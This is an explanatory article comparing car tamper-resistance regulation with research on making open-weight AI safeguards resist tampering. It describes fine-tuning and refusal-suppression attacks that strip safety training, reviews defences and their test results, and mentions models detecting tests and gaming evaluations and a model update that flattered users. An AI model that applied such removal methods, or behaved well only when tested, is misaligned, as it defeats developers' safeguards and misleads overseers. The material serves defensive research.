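# What vehicle cybersecurity regulation teaches about tamper-resistant AI models

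## What tampering means for a car and for an AI model

Tampering means altering a finished product so that a function its maker or the law meant to protect no longer works as intended. In cars it often involves software, as when a thief gets past an electronic lock, an owner switches off a pollution control, or a seller winds back the mileage. AI developers face a comparable problem because other people can train a finished model further or edit it, and some do so to remove its protections against harmful use. Carmakers and their regulators have long dealt with tampering through laws, locks, inspections and penalties. How much of that experience applies to AI models, which are files of numbers rather than registered machines?

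### Type approval and vehicle software

In the European Union, a carmaker must get a car's design officially approved before selling it. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines this process, called type approval, as one in which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant administrative and technical requirements. The authority is a national body that can also refuse or withdraw certificates. It designates test laboratories, called technical services, to do much of the practical work.

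Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency explains type approval in *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*. An independent body tests samples of the vehicle and checks that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep later production in line with those samples, a requirement known as conformity of production. A vehicle cannot be approved without these arrangements. Under the EU scheme, the manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle. Suppliers often already hold approvals for their own systems and components. Whole-vehicle approval builds on those, and the rest of the EU accepts it without further testing, according to the agency's *European Community Whole Vehicle Type Approval (ECWVTA)*. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the trade association NTEA notes in its *Commercial Vehicle Certification Series Part Three*.

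A certificate of conformity describes the car as it left the factory. It does not cover what an owner, a garage or a thief might do to the car years later, and much of that now involves software.

Software reached cars through electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run a vehicle's functions. *The Transformative Impact of Software Defined Vehicles on the Automotive Industry*, by Tike, Atluri and Moavenzadeh, traces the first mass-produced unit to the 1968 Volkswagen Type 3, where it controlled fuel injection with analogue electronics. The paper dates the first true engine software to a Bosch unit in the 1979 BMW 7 series. Cars later accumulated hundreds of ECUs, each with one or very few functions. Each unit normally kept its supplier's software for life, and new features came only with a new model year.

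The International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026) describes a move towards fewer electronic control units, run by central computers, and towards wireless software updates, which Tesla introduced in 2012. Manufacturers can now repair defects, patch security holes and add functions long after the sale, and some sell premium functions by subscription. This also gives some owners a new motive to alter the software, since the car may already contain functions they have not paid for.

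### Weights, fine-tuning and access to a model

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text, images or sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on selected material, which changes the weights again to suit the model to a task or to instil a behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon.

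A programmer limits a car's speed by writing an instruction, and the carmaker can seal the ECU that holds it. A refusal that comes from training is a tendency rather than a written instruction. It is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so the developer has no separate part to seal.

Developers also place safeguards around a model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers. These are part of the system that runs the model, as ChatGPT has run GPT-5 and other models, and they fail in different ways from safeguards built into the model itself. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the provider therefore runs the filters and controls the points of access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Its developer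 may publish filters alongside it, but users can run the model without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable.

Several providers of hosted models have offered fine-tuning as a service, a middle option between hosted access alone and published weights. The customer supplies training data, and the provider fine-tunes the model on its own machines without releasing the weights. This is safer than publishing them, but researchers have removed protections from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this and adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

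### Definitions of tampering

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, defines tampering as inactivating or modifying the engine, the pollution controls, the traction battery, the odometer or certain monitoring systems, including their software and data, with the result that the vehicle no longer complies with the regulation. An alteration that leaves the car compliant is therefore not tampering. An EU definition from 2009, in *Article 3 Definitions*, instead counted an alteration as tampering if it worsened emissions, "whether intended or not".

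AI researchers define tampering by where the change occurs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) distinguishes attacks that work through the wording of a request from tampering attacks, which modify a model's weights or its activations, the intermediate values it computes while handling a request. This definition doesn't refer to an approved design, so it doesn't distinguish lawful modifications from unlawful ones. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) comes closer to such a distinction. It counts a model as successfully tampered with if the model complies with more unsafe requests than before and keeps most of its general ability. It also separates malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards.

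Tampering means much the same thing for a car as for an AI model. It is a change to the product itself that disables or weakens something the maker or the law meant to protect. How much the person responsible is to blame depends on their intent, but a company can make a model less safe without meaning to, for example by fine-tuning it on innocent customer-service transcripts.

### Three adversaries

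Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard or protected function by altering the product. How much resistance a product needs depends on who is tampering, and in everyday use "tampering" covers acts by people in quite different positions.

One kind of tamperer is an outsider who attacks the owner, as a car thief does. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to consider threats that include manipulation of remote keys and of immobilisers, the devices that keep an engine from starting without the right key. For AI, the victim is someone who downloads a model without knowing that someone else has altered it. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) lists a redistributor, a disgruntled employee and a piece of malware as possible culprits, and warns that the change would be very hard to detect with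 conventional testing. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models more exposed to this, because they often pass through many hands in several countries before they reach a user. In such cases the owner, the maker and the regulator all want the protection to hold.

Sometimes a car's owner is the one removing a restriction. The European Union describes the removal or deactivation of pollution controls as a well-known problem, and an owner who does this has the car, the tools and as much time as the job takes. Similarly, a person can download an open-weight AI model and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. But many owners have honest reasons to want access to a product's inner workings. Euro 7 requires manufacturers to give independent firms the access they strictly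 need to develop and install replacement parts, so that measures against tampering do not stifle competition. People who adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking need the same access to the weights as people who want to remove its safeguards.

The third adversary is the manufacturer, who deceives the regulator. Euro 7 has separate terms for this, "manipulation device" and "manipulation strategy", which cover a vehicle that appears compliant in a regulatory test but fails to comply on the road. The older term is "defeat device". An example would be a diesel car that cleans its exhaust fully in the laboratory but only partly in traffic. Nobody has altered such a car since it left the factory, and locking its software doesn't prevent the deception, because the manufacturer made the lock.

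An AI developer could do the same by training a model to behave well whenever a request resembled a safety test. But the closest documented parallel can arise without a dishonest developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release. As with the diesel, a good test result stops being evidence of good behaviour outside the test. A penalty for deceit would not solve this problem when the developer has deceived no one.

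### What "repurposing" a model can mean

People who worry about misuse often speak of repurposing a model, and the word hides three aims.

Someone may tamper with an AI model to remove its refusals. The model still has the knowledge it gained in pre-training, and fine-tuning has only taught it to withhold some of it. Removing the refusals is a little like removing the speed limiter from an engine that could always go faster. It can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

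Adding a harmful skill differs from removing refusals because the model has to learn something it could not do, or could not do well, which takes suitable examples and further training. The equivalent on a car would be fitting a part that the approved design never had. For example, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. A developer can defend against added skills by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who wants the skill must supply that material, but this does little against the removal of refusals.

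The remaining aim is to use an unaltered model for a harmful end, as a bank robber might use an ordinary family car. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a test in which Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up and no attempt to get round a refusal. Around a third of the responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. Two of the models had been deliberately stripped of their safeguards and complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. They raise the overall figure somewhat, but most of the assistance came from the other 25.

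Only removing a refusal and adding a skill involve tampering with weights. A perfectly tamper-resistant model would still be dangerous if it answered harmful questions, and the remedy would be better training, filters or control over who may use it.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Cases from the car industry differ so much from one another that simply comparing them with AI proves little. A lock that stops thieves may not stop owners, and a rule that works for a car in a garage may not work for a model file. Four questions help identify the differences that matter.

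1. Who holds the product? A car sits with its owner, who can work on it unobserved. A hosted model sits with its provider, who can watch how customers use it. With an open-weight model, everyone who downloads it holds a complete copy, and none of them needs the developer's permission to open it up.

2. Who holds the keys? A manufacturer can protect software with a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. Making a valid signature requires a secret key, and the protection is only as good as the secret. The threats listed by UNECE accordingly include both the compromise of a software provider's keys and the extraction of keys from a vehicle. The provider of a hosted model has an equivalent in its control over accounts and servers. A person with downloaded weights needs no key at all to run an altered version on their own computer.

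3. Can one success be copied to all units? A thief who forces a steering lock gets one car. A modified ECU file may suit every car of the same type, but someone still has to install it in each of them. Altered weights need no such labour. One skilled person strips the model and uploads the result, and everyone after that downloads it ready-made. Stripped versions circulate on the same public repositories as the originals and just as conveniently, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point observes. For an open-weight model, then, the relevant measure of tamper resistance is what it costs the most capable attacker who is willing to share, and the average user's lack of skill is little comfort.

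4. Can the maker still reach the product after sale? Wireless updates have given carmakers a reach they lacked when software stayed on a unit for life. AI offers an unusually clean contrast within one company, which Casper and colleagues describe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but copies elsewhere go on working. Borders do not help much either: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks spread across countries once the weights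 are out. A car that its maker cannot reach must still carry a registration and may have to pass a roadworthiness inspection. A model on a private computer faces neither.

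## Safeguards built into model weights and how they have fared in tests

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can rely only on protections already built into the weights. To make these protections last, researchers have tried training models against simulated attacks, designing them to break down when attacked, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of them from the start. Keeping the knowledge out has the best record so far, though it suits only some kinds of harm.

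### Why refusal training comes off easily

In each step of fine-tuning, an algorithm runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers slightly closer to those in the examples. Developers use this process to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers use it to teach the model to comply. Attackers need very little fine-tuning. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful questions with harmful answers were enough.

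Refusals are fragile because refusal training changes little in the model. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while teaching a model to refuse takes far fewer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, who described what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" around unchanged abilities. An attacker only has to remove this wrapper to use those abilities.

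### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence that several later studies test. TAR adapts meta-learning, which is normally used to look for weights from which a model will learn new tasks quickly, to look for weights from which it will learn harmful tasks badly.

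The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering, and then trains it further to meet this objective:

minimise over θ:  λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a penalty that is high when the attacked model is still useful for harm and low when it is not. The developer calculates it on D_TR, a set of texts about the dangerous subject. E means the average over attacks drawn from a training collection. The first half of the objective therefore favours weights that stay safe after an attack, rather than weights that are only safe before one.

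The second half keeps the model useful. Without it, the easiest solution would be to ruin the model. It has two ingredients of its own:

L_retain( θ; D_retain ) = E[ L_LM( θ, x ) + ‖ h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x) ‖² ]

In this formula, x is a harmless text from the set D_retain, and L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the text's next word. The text produces activations h_θ(x) inside the model, and produced h_θ₀(x) before tamper-resistance training began. The squared distance between the two penalises the model for processing harmless text differently than it did before. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain weight the tamper-resistance and retention terms, and their ratio was four to one in the biosecurity experiments.

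Each round of training runs 64-step attacks, measures the penalty at the attacked weights, and applies the resulting correction to the original weights. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because it may not be feasible to calculate exactly how changing the original weights would alter the attack's outcome.

The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. A model trained this way learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead pushes the attacked model towards maximum uncertainty about the next word, and this eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

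Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Guessing yields 25 percent. The unprotected model answered 70.5 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly. An older defence lowered this to 31.2 percent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 64.9 percent. With TAR, the average after 26 attacks was 35.2 percent. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects they tested.

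Results varied widely around the average of 35.2. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model at 30 percent or below, but six brought it back above 50, and the strongest reached 68, almost the score of the unprotected model. Since one successful attacker can share the tampered model with everybody, the highest score matters more than the average. TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, the model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, against 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

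### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claim for TAR between versions of their paper. In a 2024 preprint, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and ran attacks for 500 steps by default.

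By then Qi, Wei and colleagues had examined several case studies of such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The final TAR paper cites their work and thanks five of them for discussions. Qi and colleagues concluded that evaluating these defences is exceedingly difficult and can easily mislead people into thinking that a safeguard is more durable than it is. They advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats that they had examined rigorously. O'Brien and colleagues report that both this group and Che and colleagues found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning attacks, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

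Other defences have followed the same pattern as TAR. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when outside teams attack, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. The gap probably has less to do with dishonesty than with effort, since people who build a defence have usually spent more time making it work than trying to break it.

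### Models that break down under attack

Another approach is to let the attack go ahead but make it self-defeating. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a developer doesn't strictly need a model to refuse, only that it never give a harmful answer. A model that has become useless meets that condition.

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) trains a model to answer harmful questions with good but irrelevant text. Asked how to kill someone, the model might explain how to make coffee. Malicious fine-tuning then has to make harmful answers more likely than these irrelevant ones, which also makes the model less likely to produce the competent, harmless prose that its usefulness depends on. The attacker should end up with a model that can't follow any instructions, including harmful ones.

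Chen and colleagues support this with two theorems that treat an attacked model as a mixture of the original and an ideal harmful model. The first bounds how accurate the mixture can be at safe behaviour, and in their analysis that accuracy is likely to fall. The second establishes that under some conditions the mixture's general ability falls too. This does not guarantee that a real attack would reduce general ability, because the theorem only shows that such conditions exist in a simplified model, consisting of a feature selector and a linear classifier, and a real attack may not meet them.

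SEAM, a related defence by Wang and colleagues, works on the training process more directly. Its central term, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set it out, is:

L_SD = sim( ∇L(harmful), ∇L(benign) )

The symbol ∇L(harmful) is the gradient for harmful answers, the direction in which moving the weights would make the model worse at them most quickly. Training moves the weights the opposite way. ∇L(benign) is the gradient for ordinary answers, and sim measures how closely the two directions agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Lowering sim makes the directions conflict, so each training step that improves harmful answers also worsens ordinary ones.

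Both SDD and SEAM damage the model only if an attacker fine-tunes it, so they do not stop someone who gets around its refusals in another way.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

TAR, SDD and SEAM all start from a model that already has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, to test whether a model could be kept from acquiring that knowledge.

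The full version of the filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for listed terms associated with biological threats and let through any that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90 percent of the documents with very little computing. A small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents then judged the rest, so that ordinary biology texts would not be discarded merely for mentioning pathogens. The filtering used less than one percent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught, about 8 to 9 percent of all documents.

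The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the proxy subjects and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, more than ten times what defences added after pre-training could withstand. Those 300 million tokens are still only about 0.05 percent of the text the model was originally trained on, so the resistance is small compared with the training needed to build a model.

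The filtered models could still use information missing from their training when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of the defences they tried held up against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

From the studies available, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, does not. They mention one attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, that was ineffective even for technical knowledge. In fields such as computer security, where good and bad uses draw on the same knowledge, it is unclear what a developer could safely remove. Larger models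 learn more from each example, so they might need stricter filtering than the fairly small ones in this experiment. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model also can't filter it out without training the model again.

### What a tamper-resistance score measures

A useful score for a safeguard has to combine the attacker's budget, the harmful ability the attacker regains, and the general ability the model keeps. A claim such as "resists 500 steps" leaves out most of this information.

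The attacker's budget is usually given as a number of steps or tokens, which is hard to translate into effort. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Measures of harmful ability are indirect because nobody wants a public test of whether a model's instructions for a weapon work. WMDP tests related knowledge instead. StrongREJECT, another common measure, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, but a convincing answer may still be wrong.

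Both defences and attacks can damage a model's general ability. As an extreme example of a damaging defence, Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting a model with random noise would make it perfectly tamper-resistant. When Hossain and colleagues let an attack maximise the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B without any other constraint, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model looks dangerous because it complies with harmful requests, but it may be too incompetent to help anyone.

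Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine all this in a single number. At each point t of an attack they multiply safety, defined as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, by capability, its average score on three general tests. They then add up the products over the attack's whole length T:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Multiplying the safety and capability scores means that a model must be both safe and capable at the same time to score well. Measuring throughout the attack distinguishes a model whose safeguards last for 400 steps from one whose safeguards fail at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

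Of the eleven models compared, the two that scored highest, at 0.358 and 0.334, had no special defence against tampering. Among Llama models of eight billion weights, one with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions per test. TAR came last, at 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. It scored very high on safety, at 0.917, but only 0.144 on capability.

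The TAR model's safety score of 0.917 means that it answered about 8 percent of the four-option questions correctly, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It was probably failing to produce usable answers at all. The metric also counts small models as safe if they never knew much biology. A single score makes models easy to compare, but explaining a result requires looking at the score's components.

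### Fine-tuning attacks on many models

The broadest test to date is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights. Five of the models had special defences. For each model, they searched automatically through 40 variations of each attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth.

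No model withstood its worst attack, which raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 in every case. Undefended models with seven to eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Greater size gave no protection either, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 in a smaller trial. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest effect of the five defences, but the model it protected scored about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Wrongly formatted answers caused 0.08 of this loss, and incorrect answers caused the rest.

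Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, again with little success. Two of the defences cut the general-knowledge scores of Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more. SDD, the coffee-recipe defence, left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both instruction-following models. TAR lowered harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not reduce it on the other two.

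Several defences had been designed with weaker attackers in mind, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack and tuned two of the defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. This explains some of the optimism in earlier papers, because a paper that reported only the weakened attack would make the defences look much more effective than they are.

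TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing. Hossain and colleagues did not examine filtered models that lack the knowledge in the first place, so their results do not count against data filtering.

### Attacks that need no training

A model that withstands fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to an attack that takes less compute. Earlier research found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single pattern in its activations, and an attacker who has the weights can suppress that pattern without training the model. Kuo and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three standard sets of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded before and after the attack.

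| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM made the model refuse more reliably in normal use but gave little protection once the refusals were suppressed. This is expected, since SEAM penalises training and no training took place. TAR did better, but this may be partly because the model was weaker. It scored 47.4 percent on general knowledge, against 68.0 percent for the model with ordinary refusal training, and a weaker model may give fewer answers that count as harmful. TAR's figures are also less certain than they look, because what seems to be the same search yields 68 percent on AdvBench and 77 percent on HarmBench elsewhere in the paper.

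Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it, so their success rate reflects an attacker persistent enough to try them all. Trying only ten versions, chosen in advance, still achieved 85 percent of that rate on average. Another attack, which steers the opening words of the model's reply, had much less effect by itself.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, supports the same conclusion. It tests attacks through instructions and the opening of the reply, as well as attacks that suppress refusals inside the model. The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers had built safety into its pre-training. Harmful answers increased substantially. The SafeLM result suggests that building in safety from pre-training is not enough by itself. This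 fits the view of Casper and colleagues that removing a field of knowledge lasts better than shaping a general tendency to behave well.

Kuo and colleagues responded by adding the new attack to the training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), reduced the success rate of refusal suppression on the Llama model from 99 to 65 percent, but fine-tuning attacks still succeeded about 77 percent of the time, as often as before. TAR alone lowered both rates, to 83 percent for suppression and 50 percent for fine-tuning, and adding ART lowered them further, to 67 and 43 percent.

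This illustrates why a model that survives a list of attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Training against an attack teaches a model to resist that attack and perhaps similar ones, but the knowledge the attacker wants is still in the weights, where other attacks can reach it. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of alteration that can weaken a model's safety but that nobody has yet studied as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models, including cutting parts out of a model, merging it with another and storing its weights less precisely. A carmaker knows roughly where a thief can stand and what he can reach, whereas an attacker who has a model's weights can change any of several billion numbers.

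### Stronger simulated attacks

Some researchers think that the trouble with adversarial training lies in how little of it there has been. A 64-step simulated attack prepares a model poorly for a real attack of 2,000 steps, but simulating long attacks in every round of training is too expensive. A group at Tsinghua University and other institutions proposes a shortcut called PATCHER in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*. They run one long attack, record the total shift δ that it causes in the weights, and reuse that shift for many rounds of defence. The defender minimises

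α · L( θ + δ ) + (1 − α) · L( θ )

where L is the model's error on safe answers to harmful questions. The first term asks for safe answers from the attacked weights and the second for safe answers from the weights as they are, with α setting the balance. The group also derives a bound on how far the training signal strays from the ideal one. The bound tightens as the simulated attack approaches the real one in length, and reusing the same shift for a while adds only a small error. The proof assumes small steps and a smooth landscape around the model, so it is better read as a reason to try the method than as a promise of safety.

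In the main experiment, the researchers attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with data that was one-fifth harmful. AdvBench requests then succeeded 56.0 percent of the time with ordinary safety training and 18.2 percent with PATCHER, which is the 67.5 percent relative reduction the paper advertises. On the two other sets of requests, success fell from 38.8 to 18.1 percent and from 58.6 to 26.5 percent. The model could still learn mathematics from harmless examples about as well as before. In the researchers' tests, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, with 91.2 percent of AdvBench requests succeeding.

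Resistance to one kind of attack can carry over, at least in part, to another. PATCHER does not train models against attacks that only reword the request, but the strongest of three such attacks succeeded 53.5 percent of the time against it, compared with 95.5 percent against ordinary safety training.

The protection carried over less well to unfamiliar fine-tuning data. With one such dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell only from 76.1 to 71.4 percent. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and simulating attacks of more than about 300 steps brought diminishing returns. The method dates from June 2026, and these results come from its developers. Given what happened to TAR, it would be sensible to wait until an outside team has attacked the method before relying on these numbers.

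### Limits in principle and the value of raising costs

Safeguards in the weights cannot stop attackers who can afford to train a model of their own without them, so Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the pre-training cost. Even against attackers with less money, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that a defence can at best make this sufficiently onerous. They also raise the possibility that post-training may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge. The experiments with supplied documents suggest another limit. Most of a model's usefulness comes from its ability to read a text and apply it, and a developer can hardly remove that ability for dangerous texts alone when the user controls the weights.

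Defenders of this research can accept nearly all of that, because a safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker. Despite their warnings, Qi and colleagues see promise in increasing the resources an attack requires, even when the adversary can fine-tune the model directly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that this resource requirement will be most of the remaining barrier once AI models can do the engineering work of removing a safeguard for people who lack the skill.

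The strength of the argument depends on how much an attack costs and how many people have to pay for it. If the computing costs on the order of tens of dollars, that cost is currently low. Gathering suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, particularly for a filtered model that has to learn a subject from scratch, but Casper and colleagues consider this an open question. When attackers share their results, only the first has to pay, so a tenfold increase in the cost of an attack is much less useful than it would be if every misuser had to pay.

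The argument is more persuasive for users who aren't trying to remove the safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data can weaken the refusals by accident, and modest protection may be enough in that case. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning left an undefended Llama model with an average harmfulness score of 0.35. A defence called CRL reduced this to 0.26 but made no difference against malicious attacks.

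## Cybersecurity approval as a condition of selling a car

A regulator can keep a car off the market until its maker has shown how it protects the software, whereas a safeguard in published weights has to hold without help from anyone. UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) sets the conditions for carmakers. It took effect in January 2021 and covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit (ECU). *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) notes that the EU made R155 compulsory through Regulation (EU) 2019/2144.

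### How a car gets its approval

R155 was made under a 1958 UN agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. An approval authority first assesses the manufacturer, then each vehicle design.

The company assessment covers the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes and responsibilities for managing cyber risks. Under the text published by UNECE, the manufacturer submits documents describing the system, signs a declaration, and demonstrates that it has processes for finding and rating risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers and responding to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The manufacturer must also monitor registered cars, using data and logs from the vehicles, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. If the authority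 is satisfied, it issues a certificate of compliance valid for up to three years. It can check the manufacturer again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements.

A manufacturer with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. It has to identify the critical elements of the design and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, covering how those elements interact with each other and with outside systems. The assessment must consider every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5. The manufacturer then has to protect the vehicle with proportionate measures and test whether they work.

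The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle of the type. It may run the tests together with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample of the risks, mainly those that the manufacturer's own assessment rated as high. Sampling this way saves effort, but a risk that the manufacturer has underrated is less likely to be tested.

Paragraph 5.1.3 lists the main grounds on which the authority must refuse approval:

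- The manufacturer did not perform the exhaustive risk assessment, or left out risks related to the Annex 5 threats.
- It did not protect the vehicle against risks that it had identified.
- It did not secure the areas of the vehicle's computers set aside for aftermarket software, if there are any.
- It did not test its security measures sufficiently before approval.

Under the next paragraph, the authority must also refuse approval if the manufacturer has given it too little information to judge the vehicle's security. The manufacturer therefore has to make the case for approval, and the authority can refuse without first finding a way to hack the car.

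After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the CSMS certificate. This could be a severe penalty because it reopens the approval of every vehicle type that depended on the certificate. The authority may also withdraw the approval of a single type if sample vehicles fail to comply. R155 itself does not provide for recalling cars already sold, so its strongest sanctions apply to future sales.

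### What Annex 5 asks for against tampering

Annex 5 lists about thirty numbered threats, most with several examples, and pairs them with about two dozen mitigations. Many of the threats come from outsiders, such as an intruder on the manufacturer's servers. Others are things an owner, or a garage working for the owner, might do.

| Entry | Threat | Matching mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | Using diagnostic access to change vehicle parameters | Security controls on external interfaces |
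| 20.4 | Falsifying driving data such as mileage or speed | Access control; possibly comparing data from different sources |
| 25.1 | Falsifying the settings of key functions, such as brakes or airbags | Access control |
| 32.1 | Adding or replacing electronic hardware, or manipulating what a sensor collects | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

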